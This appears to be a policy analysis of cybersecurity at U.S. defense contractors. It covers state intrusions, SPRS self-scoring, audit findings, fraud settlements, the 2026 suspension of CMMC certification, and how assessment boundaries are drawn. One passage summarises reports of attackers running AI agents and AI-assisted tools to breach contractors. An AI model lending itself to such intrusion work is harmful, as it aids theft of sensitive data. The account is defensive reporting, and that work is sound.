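Unlike the 2022 advisories, Recorded Future also reported attempts that may have failed. In July 2024 RedNovember scanned the networks of prominent aerospace and defense organizations, mostly American, and Recorded Future found no sign that it got into any of them. In April 2025 one of RedNovember's servers connected over two days to two VPN gateways at an American engineering and military contractor, but Recorded Future could not tell whether it succeeded. These cases tentatively suggest that many attempts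 fail, but an outside observer can easily miss a successful one.

Other hackers have avoided company defenses altogether. The Hacker News (2026) summarized findings by Google's analysts, who saw state groups focus on single devices or individuals, or work in ways that avoid endpoint detection tools, which watch individual computers for suspicious behavior. Iranian and North Korean groups approached defense employees with fake job offers. Hackers can also gain access by getting hired. Phillips reports in *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies* that a Maryland resident received 15 months in prison for helping a North Korea-linked scheme, after a Virginia company hired this person to write software for a defense contractor.

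By 2026 some hackers were using AI for parts of their work. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) summarized a November report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on a group with suspected links to China that attacked at least 19 organizations and got into, or stole data from, 10 of them. The hackers ran Cairn, a tool meant for authorized security testing, with two Chinese open-source AI models. They obtained dozens of working logins and created administrator accounts inside one victim's production system. The campaign also hit semiconductor companies and civil-society groups, so some of the ten victims may not have been defense contractors. The same month, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a separate Google finding of AI-assisted hacking in the aerospace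 sector.

### Whether the attackers would have tried harder

There are two ways to interpret these intrusions. One is that state hackers mostly get in through weak passwords and old software, so a contractor that meets the basic requirements removes most of its risk. The other is that the hackers used these methods because they were enough, and would have switched to better ones if contractors had closed the easy routes.

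The agencies' advisories support both readings. CISA and its partners blamed "simple passwords, unpatched systems, and unsuspecting employees", which fits the first. But they also wrote that as contractors fix known flaws, the hackers change their methods to find new ways in. The hackers who stole from the second organization wrote a custom program for it after studying its files, so they were able and willing to put effort into a single victim. Simple tools are therefore weak evidence of limited ability, and Recorded Future adds that skilled groups may choose free tools on purpose, because widely used tools make it harder to tell who is behind an attack.

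The share of breaches that compliance prevents depends on how often hackers turn to more expensive methods, such as a secret software flaw, when ordinary ones fail. In a hypothetical example, ordinary methods work against 30 of every 100 contractors that ignore the requirements and 6 of every 100 that meet them, while the expensive methods work half the time against either group. If hackers turn to the expensive methods after one failure in ten, they breach about 34 of the 100 noncompliant contractors and 11 of the 100 compliant ones, so compliance prevents two thirds of the breaches. If they do so after every failure, they breach 65 and 53, and compliance prevents less than a fifth.

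A secret software flaw is expensive to find and may stop working once a victim discovers it, so a state will not want to use one on every supplier of brackets. RedNovember approached dozens of unrelated organizations within four days, which suggests that it takes whatever is open and moves on. The Russian hackers, by contrast, kept finding new accounts after their victims reset the old ones, although they were already inside and the extra effort was small. The basic requirements therefore probably protect a typical supplier quite well, but protect a company with submarine or fighter designs much less, since a state may want that company's data badly enough to accept the expense.

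AI tools could make it easier for attackers to keep trying to break in. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency responded to numerous US incidents involving software in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. CISA found that these tools let hackers attack more organizations and try more routes into each one, though they do not use new methods or exploit new kinds of flaws. A contractor that has closed all the ordinary routes should still benefit, but one that meets 105 of the 110 requirements is in a worse position than before, because an automated attacker is more likely to find the gaps left by the other five.

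## Contractors that graded their own security

The 2022 advisories did not give any victim's score against the 110 requirements, and a score might have shown little, because most contractors calculated their own. Companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) have had to meet the requirements since the end of 2017, but they have had to post a score in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) only since November 30, 2020. Government staff have checked only some of these scores, and since the Defense Department suspended third-party certification in July 2026, most contractors have again relied mainly on self-assessment.

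Department staff can look up any contractor's SPRS score. The contractor can see its own, and the public can see none of them.

### How the score works

A company starts with 110 points and subtracts points for requirements it has not met. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces the department's scoring method, which weights the requirements by the damage that a failure could do. Forty-four requirements are worth up to 5 points each, because failing one could lead to "significant exploitation of the network" or theft of CUI. Another 14, whose absence has a more confined effect, are worth 3 points each, and 51 are worth 1 point each. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because a company without one cannot be scored. Deductions can total 313 points, so the lowest score is −203.

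A partly met requirement normally counts as unmet, even if the company has a plan to finish it. The method gives partial credit for only two requirements. A company loses 3 points instead of 5 if its multifactor login covers only remote users and administrators, and 3 instead of 5 if its encryption product lacks federal validation.

A hypothetical machine shop with 60 employees makes brackets for a military aircraft. It has a security plan, a firewall, antivirus software and locked doors, but falls short in nine places.

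| What the shop has failed to do | Requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extend multifactor login beyond remote users and administrators | 3.5.3 | 3 |
| Use encryption with federal validation | 3.13.11 | 3 |
| Scan its systems for known flaws | 3.11.2 | 5 |
| Analyze logs from different machines together | 3.3.5 | 5 |
| Control the use of USB drives | 3.8.7 | 5 |
| Limit each account to what the job requires | 3.1.5 | 3 |
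| Lock accounts after repeated failed logins | 3.1.8 | 1 |
| Disable accounts that nobody uses | 3.5.6 | 1 |
| Write plans for correcting these failures | 3.12.2 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **29** |

The shop meets 101 of the 110 requirements, or 92 percent, but scores 81, below the 88 required for even a conditional CMMC Level 2 status. Writing the missing plans alone would raise the score to 84. Fixing both one-point account problems would raise it only to 83, even though the hackers in the 2022 advisories guessed passwords and used a former employee's account.

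The points therefore correspond only loosely to the methods state hackers use. A company could allow unlimited password guesses, leave old accounts open, give staff more access than they need, and fail to restrict or log the use of administrator functions, and still score 104.

A company can honestly score 110 without having every requirement in place on every machine. The method lets it count a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" that it is correcting, with no fixed time limit, or despite a lasting exception, such as a factory machine that cannot run the required software. The company has to document these cases, but it decides for itself what is reasonable.

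The department rates its confidence in a self-assessed score as "Low". Its staff can do a "Medium" assessment by reading the security plan and looking for descriptions that do not meet the requirements. In a "High" assessment they also examine evidence and watch demonstrations, though they do not need access to the network. All three assessments use the same point values, and eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* uses them for CMMC Level 2 as well.

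### What the Inspector General found

In June 2018, the month the Washington Post reported the Sea Dragon theft, the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Inspector General to check whether contractors were protecting CUI. The resulting *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2019) started with 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors did not choose their sample of 26 at random, so the results cannot be projected onto the rest. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government networks, then added one contractor from an earlier audit, for a total of ten.

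One of these ten contractors used government equipment. The report includes it because classified information it had spilled stayed on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years. The auditors examined security at the other nine and found weaknesses at all of them.

None of the nine contractors fully enforced multifactor login when the audit began, although all nine had contracts containing the DFARS clause. Two fixed this during the audit, so the report's summary counts seven. One small contractor said the measure was a financial hardship. Another thought it unnecessary because its building was secure. A third had been cited for the same failure in May 2017 and had still not fully fixed it in November 2018, because its administrators had to set up 200 workstations by hand.

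Six contractors did not fix known flaws on time, and two others did not scan for them. At one contractor, a September 2018 scan still found 432 of the 638 flaws that a July scan had listed, including 37 rated critical. One of the unfixed flaws dated from December 2015. The company had no list of what remained to be fixed because, an official said, keeping one would take too much effort. Another contractor had a rule that serious flaws be fixed within 48 hours, but five were still there after four months. The ninth contractor managed its flaws well.

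Some of the other findings were weaker. The auditors reported inadequate passwords at seven contractors, but NIST SP 800-171 sets no minimum length, and the 15-character minimum the auditors favored applied only to the department's own systems. The department's Chief Information Officer refused to extend it to contractors, arguing that the rules on CUI did not allow it. The auditors could therefore fault a company's passwords even if they complied with the standard.

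The audit also found that the department did not know which of its contractors held CUI. Contracting offices did not check a company's security before awarding a contract. They often failed to mark the CUI they sent or to say what kind it was, so contractors would have had trouble protecting it.

Four years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) combined that audit with four others from 2018 to 2023. The five audits covered 29 contractors, some more than once. One, from 2020, concerned the department's data and technology for artificial intelligence and led to 14 recommendations after visits to two contractors. The Inspector General's staff had also helped the Justice Department with five investigations of companies suspected of lying about their compliance. The same failures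 recurred across the audits and investigations.

| Weakness | Audits (of 5) | Fraud investigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find or fix known flaws in time | 4 | 5 |
| Did not enforce multifactor login or strong passwords | 4 | 2 |
| Did not produce and review activity logs | 3 | 4 |
| Did not monitor or control physical access | 3 | 4 |
| Did not scan for viruses and malicious code | 2 | 4 |
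| Did not disable unused accounts | 1 | 3 |

An audit appears in the table if at least some of its contractors had the weakness, so the numbers do not give the share of contractors that failed. The Inspector General also tested only selected requirements, and the five investigated companies were already under suspicion. The evidence is still useful because the failures are basic. The hackers in the 2022 advisories relied on unfixed flaws and forgotten accounts, and a company can deal with both without a large security team.

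By October 2023, the department had not carried out 24 of the 116 recommendations from the five audits. Seven of those were from the 2019 audit, including a recommendation to check contractors' security before awarding contracts.

### Claimed scores and real ones

The Justice Department treats a false claim of compliance as fraud under the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money is liable for up to three times the damages, plus penalties. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. In October 2021 the department started a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to apply the law to contractors' security.

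MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and Air Force, posted a score of 104 on January 21, 2021. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), the company admitted that it had no consolidated security plan for its systems until that day. In 2022 it hired a consultant, who reported in July that the score was −142 and that about 22 percent of the requirements were in place. MORSECORP did not replace the 104 in the database until June 2023, almost eleven months after the consultant's report and three months after the government subpoenaed it. It also admitted that for more than four years it used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the federal cloud standard.

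The company paid $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower's share was $851,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The consultant's score of −142 was for July 2022, so the true score on the day MORSECORP claimed 104 is unknown. Some of the gap was also due to paperwork, since 28 of the 72 corrections the consultant proposed concerned only documentation. But the other 44 involved technical work, and the company admitted that it had lacked controls whose absence could allow large thefts of data. Once the government was investigating, the score rose quickly, to 57 in June 2023, 82 that October and 110 in May 2024. The company could therefore meet the standard, at least once it had a strong reason to.

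LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, is a rare case in which the public can compare a contractor's own score with one from DIBCAC, the Defense Department's assessment center. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company, signed in June 2026, records that LOGZONE posted a perfect 110 in October 2021. In February 2024 DIBCAC gave it −170, a loss of 280 of the 313 available points.

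DIBCAC's Medium assessment was based on the security plan, so LOGZONE may have had some protections that its plan did not describe. But the Justice Department alleged that the company had failed to implement required controls and knew it. LOGZONE paid $507,144 without any finding of liability. According to *Logged Out* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the company had received only about $682,000 under the two Navy contracts involved, and the case began with DIBCAC's assessment, not a whistleblower. The Navy was still paying LOGZONE's invoices in March 2025, thirteen months after the −170 score.

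Large companies have also faced allegations. In May 2025 Raytheon, its parent company RTX and the Nightwing companies agreed to pay $8.4 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, Raytheon allegedly used an internal development system that had no security plan and failed other requirements for unclassified work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021. The government did not cite a posted score. It treated Raytheon's billing under contracts that required compliance as a claim of compliance. Nightwing was involved because it later acquired the business, which sold cybersecurity services. A former Raytheon director of engineering brought the case and received $1,512,000.

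The facts are less certain than in the MORSECORP case. In their *Settlement Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, Raytheon and Nightwing deny the allegations. The agreement also states that Raytheon replaced the system. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that Raytheon told some government customers in May 2020 that the system did not comply. If so, part of the government knew about the problem a year before the end of the period the settlement covers.

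The number of such cases is a poor measure of how many contractors exaggerate their security. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Settles Another Cyber FCA Suit* (2025) counted Raytheon's as the tenth settlement under the initiative and the fourth about NIST SP 800-171. Each case requires an insider willing to sue or an inspection, and most contractors have had neither.

In 2021, when MORSECORP and LOGZONE posted their scores, the department set no minimum score for winning a contract. One likely reason to exaggerate anyway is that the clause requires contractors to implement all 110 requirements, so an honest −142 is a written admission that the company is breaking its contract. A bad score might also lose the company work with larger contractors, which may use the same method to assess their suppliers. An inflated score can avoid both problems until an inspector or a whistleblower exposes it. Since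 November 2025 there has been a plainer reason to exaggerate, because a contract that calls for CMMC Level 2 requires at least 88 points, even where the company assesses itself.

### What contractors say about their own scores

CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defense contractors, commissions a yearly survey of the SPRS scores they report. In *New Report Shows Defense Contractors’ Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising* (2026), the average score was 51, up from 33 in 2025, the first year the average was positive. Merrill Research questioned 302 contractors for the latest survey in May 2026.

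As scores rose, contractors became less confident in them. The share who said they were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2026. Only 1 percent felt completely prepared for CMMC certification.

CyberSheath benefits if contractors worry about their scores, and there is no way to tell from a survey whether the answers are true. Still, contractors have little reason to understate their security to a pollster. A company with the average score of 51 admits to missing 59 of the 110 points, so it has at least 12 unmet requirements. Only 63 percent of those surveyed had multifactor login, more than eight years after the deadline for adopting it.

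Confidence could have fallen because scores became less accurate or because contractors began to check them, and the survey results fit either explanation. Contractors had reason to check, since outside certification was due to become mandatory for many companies in November 2026 and the False Claims Act cases had made clear how much a wrong score could cost. A company that goes through its requirements more carefully will find mistakes in its old score and may doubt the new one too.

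Many contractors have not claimed full compliance. They posted low scores, and before CMMC entered contracts the department could hire them anyway. The department could have seen the risk of a breach at these companies in its own database.

### What a breach at such a company would prove

The Justice Department did not report an intrusion when it announced any of the three settlements. In 2022, MORSECORP had a score of 104, which indicated that it met nearly all the requirements, but it met about a fifth of them. If hackers had stolen drawings from the company that year, the theft would have been evidence that the score was false, but it would not have shown whether the requirements work. Anyone who looked up the score might still have concluded that meeting nearly all the requirements gives little protection.

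False claims of compliance also distort comparisons across many companies. Suppose that hackers breach 5 percent of compliant companies and 20 percent of noncompliant ones each year, and that 40 of 100 companies claiming compliance do not comply. The 60 compliant companies would suffer 3 breaches and the other 40 would suffer 8, for a combined rate of 11 percent. Comparing that rate with the 20 percent among companies that admit noncompliance would suggest that the standard prevents a little under half of breaches, when in this example it prevents three quarters.

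However, a defender of the standard could use this argument to dismiss almost any breach as a failure to comply, because an investigator will nearly always find that the company had missed at least one of the 110 requirements. A breach is evidence against the standard only if someone outside the company had confirmed, before the breach, that the requirements were in place.

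## Third-party certification and its suspension in 2026

Most companies holding controlled unclassified information (CUI) had graded their own security, which private firms were to check under CMMC Level 2. The Defense Department planned to start requiring these certifications widely on November 10, 2026, but suspended the plan in July. Officials, assessors and contractors disagree about whether the checks were worth their cost, and nobody has published figures on whether certified companies lose less data.

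### How a company gets certified

The contractor chooses a third-party assessor from an online marketplace, signs a contract with it and pays its fee. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that authorizes these firms, stresses in an August letter (*Press Releases*, 2026) that the contractor needs no government form or approval to do this. The department exercises its control earlier, by requiring a firm to pass a Level 2 assessment by DIBCAC before it can certify anyone, according to GAO. The firm must then assign at least three certified people to each assessment, one of whom reviews the others' work. The person in charge needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing.

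The team assesses each of the 320 objectives and can examine documents, interview staff, or test a procedure or device to do so. The company meets a requirement only if it satisfies every objective under that requirement. Under the CMMC rule, draft documents do not count as evidence.

Requirement 3.5.6, on disabling inactive accounts, has two objectives: the company must set a limit on how long an account may stay idle, and it must disable accounts that exceed the limit. An assessor might read the policy, ask an administrator about it and look through the list of accounts. If the limit is 90 days, the assessor can confirm that no active account had been idle for longer. But the company could pass this requirement while a hacker still has access to its systems, because logging in through a forgotten account every few weeks keeps that account from counting as idle.

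The team scores the company using the same method contractors use to assess themselves and uploads the result to a department database. A company that meets every requirement is certified for three years. Conditional status requires at least 88 points, and the company must then pass a second check of its gaps within 180 days. The rule allows only small gaps, mostly requirements worth one point, so a company that meets everything except scanning its systems for flaws fails with a score of 105. However, a company can hold a conditional certification while allowing unlimited password guesses and keeping unused accounts, because each is a one-point gap.

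After certification, a company's main duty is the yearly affirmation, but it needs another full assessment if it changes its network significantly. The Cyber AB considers this a strong disincentive to modernize, since a contractor that improves its security may have to pay for a second certification.

### Two thousand certifications for 80,000 companies

By August 2026, three months before the requirement was due to take effect, about 2,000 contractors had obtained a Level 2 certification, all since early 2025. That was about 2.5 percent of the roughly 80,000 that the department had expected to need one (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*).

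The supply of assessors grew quickly from a low base, from 92 authorized firms and 633 certified individuals in December 2025 to more than 110 firms and 1,100 individuals by August. But 80,000 companies on a three-year cycle would need about 27,000 assessments a year. If the 1,100 worked in groups of three, each group would have to finish an assessment about every five days, all year round. This estimate overstates the problem somewhat, because the department meant to phase the requirement in until November 2028 and a quality reviewer can serve several teams. The Cyber AB expected to have enough people by the end of 2028. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100.

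GAO also found in March 2026 that the department had six of the seven elements of a sound strategy but had not worked out what to do if the private sector could not supply enough assessments. Officials told GAO that department leaders could issue waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that frequent waivers could undermine the program. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

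GAO also found that few of the department's purchasing staff had studied the program. By September 2025, 267 people had completed the introductory course. The program office hoped that 70 percent of the intended audience, about 113,000 people, would finish within a year of the program's start. Some of that audience would choose the CMMC level for each contract, and so decide which companies had to pay for an assessor.

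### The suspension

The department had divided the introduction of CMMC into four phases.

| Phase | Planned start | What it would add to contracts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 2025 | Self-assessment | In force |
| II | November 2026 | Certification by a third-party assessor at Level 2 | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Assessment by DIBCAC at Level 3 | Under review |
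| IV | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Under review |

On July 13, Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies suspended Phase II. Davies called the program "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to bring in more suppliers quickly, in a memorandum quoted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026). Contracting officers had to remove third-party and DIBCAC assessment requirements from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

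The 110 requirements, the duty to report incidents and the self-assessments stayed in force. The department said it would rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" in the meantime.

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the program. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the task force included leaders from the department's purchasing, intelligence and legal offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House, but that Davies would not name the members. The department also asked the public for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents favored "putting this on hold and seeking some level of reform".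 That figure combines support for a pause with support for reform, and some respondents wanted only one of them. The Cyber AB, for instance, wanted reform but warned that its assessors could not survive another long pause.

The official reason for the suspension was the cost to small companies. Dave Schroeder, who directs national security initiatives at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested another reason on LinkedIn: too few contractors would have been ready by November. Both explanations are plausible. With so few companies certified, the department would have had to either accept a much smaller pool of bidders or grant the many waivers GAO had warned against.

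### The case for outside assessors

In Nextgov's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC at the department from 2019, argues for keeping its requirements but fixing the decisions about which companies they apply to. She writes that contractors could previously promise to follow basic security practices without anyone verifying it, and that foreign states noticed this gap long before Washington did. She says two subcontractors doing almost identical work can receive different assessment levels because officials judge by hand what counts as CUI. Some small firms then pay for heavy assessments they don't need, while others with sensitive data get a lighter check. She proposes that AI sort contract language first and a human official make the final decision.

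The Cyber AB defends third-party certification by ruling out the alternatives. It says the department must use contractors and cannot let them neglect its data, so contractors must assess themselves or be inspected by either the government or private firms. It argues that self-assessment has failed even with the threat of fraud lawsuits, and that the government cannot feasibly inspect so many companies. The Inspector General's audits and the MORSECORP and LOGZONE cases are good evidence that self-assessment has failed.

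In defending its program, the Cyber AB also cites its own experience. It holds CUI and had to pass a DIBCAC assessment. It admits that its earlier self-assessments were less rigorous than either the practice assessment it later bought or DIBCAC's assessment. It blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff grade their own company's security and their managers may treat every gap as the staff's failure. If the organization that oversees the assessors could not grade itself strictly, a machine shop with one part-time administrator probably can't either.

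Assessors have a conflict of interest too. The contractor chooses and pays the firm, so a firm known for failing its customers may lose business to a more lenient one. To counter this, the Cyber AB can discipline assessors under a code of conduct, the rule bars people from assessing a company they recently helped to prepare, and DIBCAC can inspect a certified company and override its status. An assessor also risks losing its authorization if it passes a company that plainly fails, whereas a contractor's employee may risk a job by pointing out failures.

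These defenses work only if somebody rechecks enough certified companies to catch a lenient assessor. In its letter, the Cyber AB reports how many companies passed, but not how many failed or how often DIBCAC reversed a certification. An assessor that passes 99 percent of its customers may be lenient or may attract only well-prepared ones, and an outsider cannot tell which without reinspections. While contractors were waiting for assessments, assessors had little reason to attract customers with easy grades. The suspension reduced demand, so assessors now have more reason to please their remaining customers.

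The Cyber AB has a stake in the outcome because it exists to run the program. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but its claim that certification "works" rests mainly on the growing number of certifications.

### The case against them

Davies has argued that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows a company's condition on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. Davies has also argued that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory running under attack, saying that it contained no mention of how to build resilience for a manufacturing line.

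The point about factories is largely right. The CMMC rule does mention factory equipment, but it tells assessors only to check that the company's security plan covers it, without testing the equipment against the other requirements. A criminal who shuts down the only supplier of a missile part could do serious harm without stealing any drawings. This is a reason to add requirements, as the Cyber AB also proposes, but it doesn't help decide who should check the existing ones. The department wrote those into contracts to stop thefts like the ones at Boeing and the Newport submarine contractor.

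The first argument is true but is a weak reason for the suspension. A self-assessment is also a snapshot, measured against the same 110 requirements and valid for the same three years, without an outsider to notice mistakes. If the requirements are a bad measure of security, the department should change them, yet it has kept them. Davies's argument could justify moving to constant monitoring, but in the interim the department has kept the snapshots and removed most of the independent assessors.

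Cost is a better argument against third-party certification. When the department simplified the program, it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports a Small Business Administration estimate that third-party certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. That would have taken 87 percent of the roughly $682,000 that LOGZONE received under the two Navy contracts in its fraud case. About three quarters of defense contractors are small businesses, and one that sells mostly to civilian customers may sensibly give up its defense work instead of paying. The department then loses a supplier and some competition, and the data held by the company's replacement is no better protected.

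Defenders of the program reply that contractors can include the cost in their prices. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) reports that Stacy Bostjanick, a department official working on CMMC, expected them to do so and was warning program managers to budget for it. This helps a company that already has a contract and some bargaining power, but a newcomer has to pay before it knows whether it will win a contract.

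The Cyber AB adds that about 80 percent of authorized assessors are small businesses, and that these firms met the same 110 requirements without being able to bill the government. The comparison is weak because assessors sell cybersecurity expertise, which a parts manufacturer has to buy.

It is harder to determine how much of the cost comes from the assessor. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* separates the cost of the assessment from the costs of preparing evidence for it and fixing what falls short. The department has required contractors to fix shortfalls since the end of 2017, whether or not anyone checks. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries, obtained by Federal News Network, of 997 of the public comments. Commenters often cited software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and confusion about which information needs protection,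 and some also cited the assessors' fees.

The two sides come closest on documentation. In Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026), the university technology association EDUCAUSE says that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. The Cyber AB had a similar experience, writing policies around individual objectives and running some exercises only to satisfy an assessment. Outside certification therefore costs more than the assessor's fee. But even a self-assessed company must have a security plan and evidence for its score, and EDUCAUSE expects that relying on self-assessment would leave universities with the cost of the requirements and a considerable risk of lawsuits.

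The suspension should save a compliant company the fee and part of the paperwork. A company that saves much more is probably not meeting the requirements.

### Meeting a standard and resisting an attack

An assessor can establish that a company meets the 110 requirements, but the value of outside certification also depends on whether meeting them would keep out a foreign intelligence service. In the earlier example, 100 companies claim compliance, 40 of them wrongly, and hackers breach 5 percent of the compliant companies and 20 percent of the others, or 11 percent overall. If assessors catch 32 of the 40, they certify 68 companies, 8 of them wrongly, and the breach rate among certified companies is about 7 percent. But if a more capable attacker breaches 20 percent of companies whether they comply or not, the rate among certified companies is also 20 percent, however good the assessors are.

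Arrington and the Cyber AB have good evidence that many contractors misreport their compliance, and it is reasonable to expect an outside assessor to catch some of them. But neither they nor Davies cite figures showing whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the department asked contractors which of the 110 requirements meaningfully reduce risk. The question suggests that the department had no good figures of its own after almost nine years of requiring them all.

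The Cyber AB's answer was multifactor login, limits on each account's access, log monitoring and prompt patching, much the same measures that are relevant to the 2022 intrusions. It also suggested having hired experts attack the company's network to show whether the defenses "stand up against a real adversary". Level 2 certification does not currently require such a test. By suggesting one, the Cyber AB concedes much of Davies's point about compliance, though there is still good reason to have someone check it.

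### The October proposals

Davies's task force first met in mid-July, and its 60 days ended in September. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the quicker steps included more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer explanations of which systems need protection.

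Marking may be the easiest place to start, since Arrington, the universities and the contractors all say that officials label information inconsistently, and the Inspector General said so in 2019. Better labels would spare some companies an unnecessary assessment without weakening security. They would also bring into the program some companies that now hold CUI without knowing it, so the total cost might not fall.

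The slower proposals would recognize work that companies have already done under other security standards, change the deadlines for closing some gaps and move contractors to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II for a narrower group of companies. If that group consisted of the companies whose data a foreign state most wants, the existing assessors could probably handle the work, and many small suppliers would avoid the fee. However, a narrower program would depend even more on officials correctly judging which companies hold sensitive data.

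These were options, and the department had announced no decision on them by early December 2026. November 10 passed without the new requirement.

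## Accreditation boundaries and intrusions that begin outside them

A CMMC status covers only the systems inside an accreditation boundary, which the company draws before the assessment, whether it grades itself or hires an assessor. Many companies keep their controlled unclassified information (CUI) in an enclave, a separated part of the network, so that the assessment covers only the enclave and whatever protects it. State hackers can begin an intrusion anywhere, including outside the boundary. In January 2024 Microsoft discovered that Russian hackers had entered through an old test environment and were reading its senior leaders' email.

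### How a company draws the line

For a Level 2 assessment, the CMMC rule in the eCFR requires a company to sort its computers, equipment, staff and buildings into five categories.

| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | Anything that stores, handles or transmits CUI | All 110 requirements |
| Security protection assets | Tools, people and places that protect the systems in scope | The requirements relevant to what they do |
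| Contractor risk managed assets | Computers that could handle CUI, but that company policy keeps from doing so | The security plan, plus a limited check if something raises questions |
| Specialized assets | Equipment that can handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure, such as factory machines and test instruments | The security plan only |
| Out-of-scope assets | Anything that cannot handle CUI, or that the company has separated from it, and that does not protect the systems that do | Nothing |

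The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) lists a broad range of security protection assets, including network administrators, security consultants, hosted VPN services and tools that collect activity logs.

Contractor risk managed assets can sit on the same network as CUI with nothing separating them. If the security plan describes them well enough, the assessor does not check them. Even when something looks wrong, the assessor may make only a limited check that does not materially add to the length or cost of the assessment. A neglected computer on the same network as controlled drawings may therefore pass because the company's policy is well written. The Defense Department introduced this category and the one for specialized equipment in late 2021, and Crowell & Moring's *CMMC 2.0 Scoping Guidance Limits the Scope of Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021) noted that they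 could reduce what assessors look at. At Level 3, assessors check both kinds of asset against the requirements, but a company may draw a smaller boundary for Level 3 inside its Level 2 boundary.

A company normally has to separate a computer from CUI to leave it out of scope. With physical separation, the machines have no connection and people carry data between them, for example on a USB drive. With logical separation, the machines are connected, but a firewall or similar tool prevents data from passing between them. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that encryption alone does not count, because it hides data without stopping the transfer. But a properly separated enclave can send encrypted CUI through the company's ordinary network equipment without bringing that equipment into scope.

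The company must be ready to justify excluding an asset from scope, but it does not have to document out-of-scope assets. The assessor works from an inventory, network diagram and security plan that the company prepares.

The boundary can also change between assessments. The company official who signs the yearly affirmation decides whether a change is big enough to need a new assessment. Adding Wi-Fi to a system certified without it requires a new assessment because nobody has checked the wireless requirements, but replacing a firewall with a newer equivalent does not. The Cyber AB says that, in its experience, new cloud services or software can accidentally change the assessed boundary.

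A company bidding for a contract must list the identifier of each assessed system it will use, and it may not put the contract's CUI on any other system. Outsiders cannot look up these identifiers, so they cannot tell whether a company's certificate covers the whole company or one room.

### How the rule treats outside providers

The FedRAMP requirement covers only cloud providers that hold CUI. If another kind of provider holds CUI, such as a firm that runs a file server for the company, the assessor examines its services as part of the company's own assessment. If a provider holds only security data, such as activity logs or administrator passwords, the assessor checks its services against the relevant requirements, and the provider needs no certification of its own. A provider that holds neither CUI nor security data falls outside the rule.

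According to the Department of Defense's *Technical Application of CMMC Requirements* (2025), outside technicians who work as extra staff count as the company's own staff, but a firm that keeps passwords to the company's machines is probably holding security data. The department also concedes a "gray area" in deciding what counts as a cloud service. The Cyber AB complains that contractors must make this technical judgment themselves with too little guidance. It would also like the department to recognize cloud providers with strong commercial certifications in place of FedRAMP. That would cost contractors less, but they would depend on an assessment whose boundary someone else drew for another purpose.

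### An enclave for 40 people

A hypothetical company of 500 people makes pumps, mostly for civilian ships. Forty employees work on a Navy contract that involves CUI. They keep the drawings in a FedRAMP-authorized cloud service and open them on virtual desktops. These run on a server, which sends each employee's laptop only a picture of the screen and receives keystrokes and mouse movements in return. The whole company uses one login service.

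| What the company has | Category | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual desktops and drawings for 40 employees | CUI assets | Checks all 110 requirements, relying on the cloud provider's authorization for the provider's share |
| The login service for all 500 employees | Security protection asset | Checks the relevant requirements, such as multifactor login |
| Four administrators and an outside firm that monitors logs | Security protection assets | Checks the relevant requirements |
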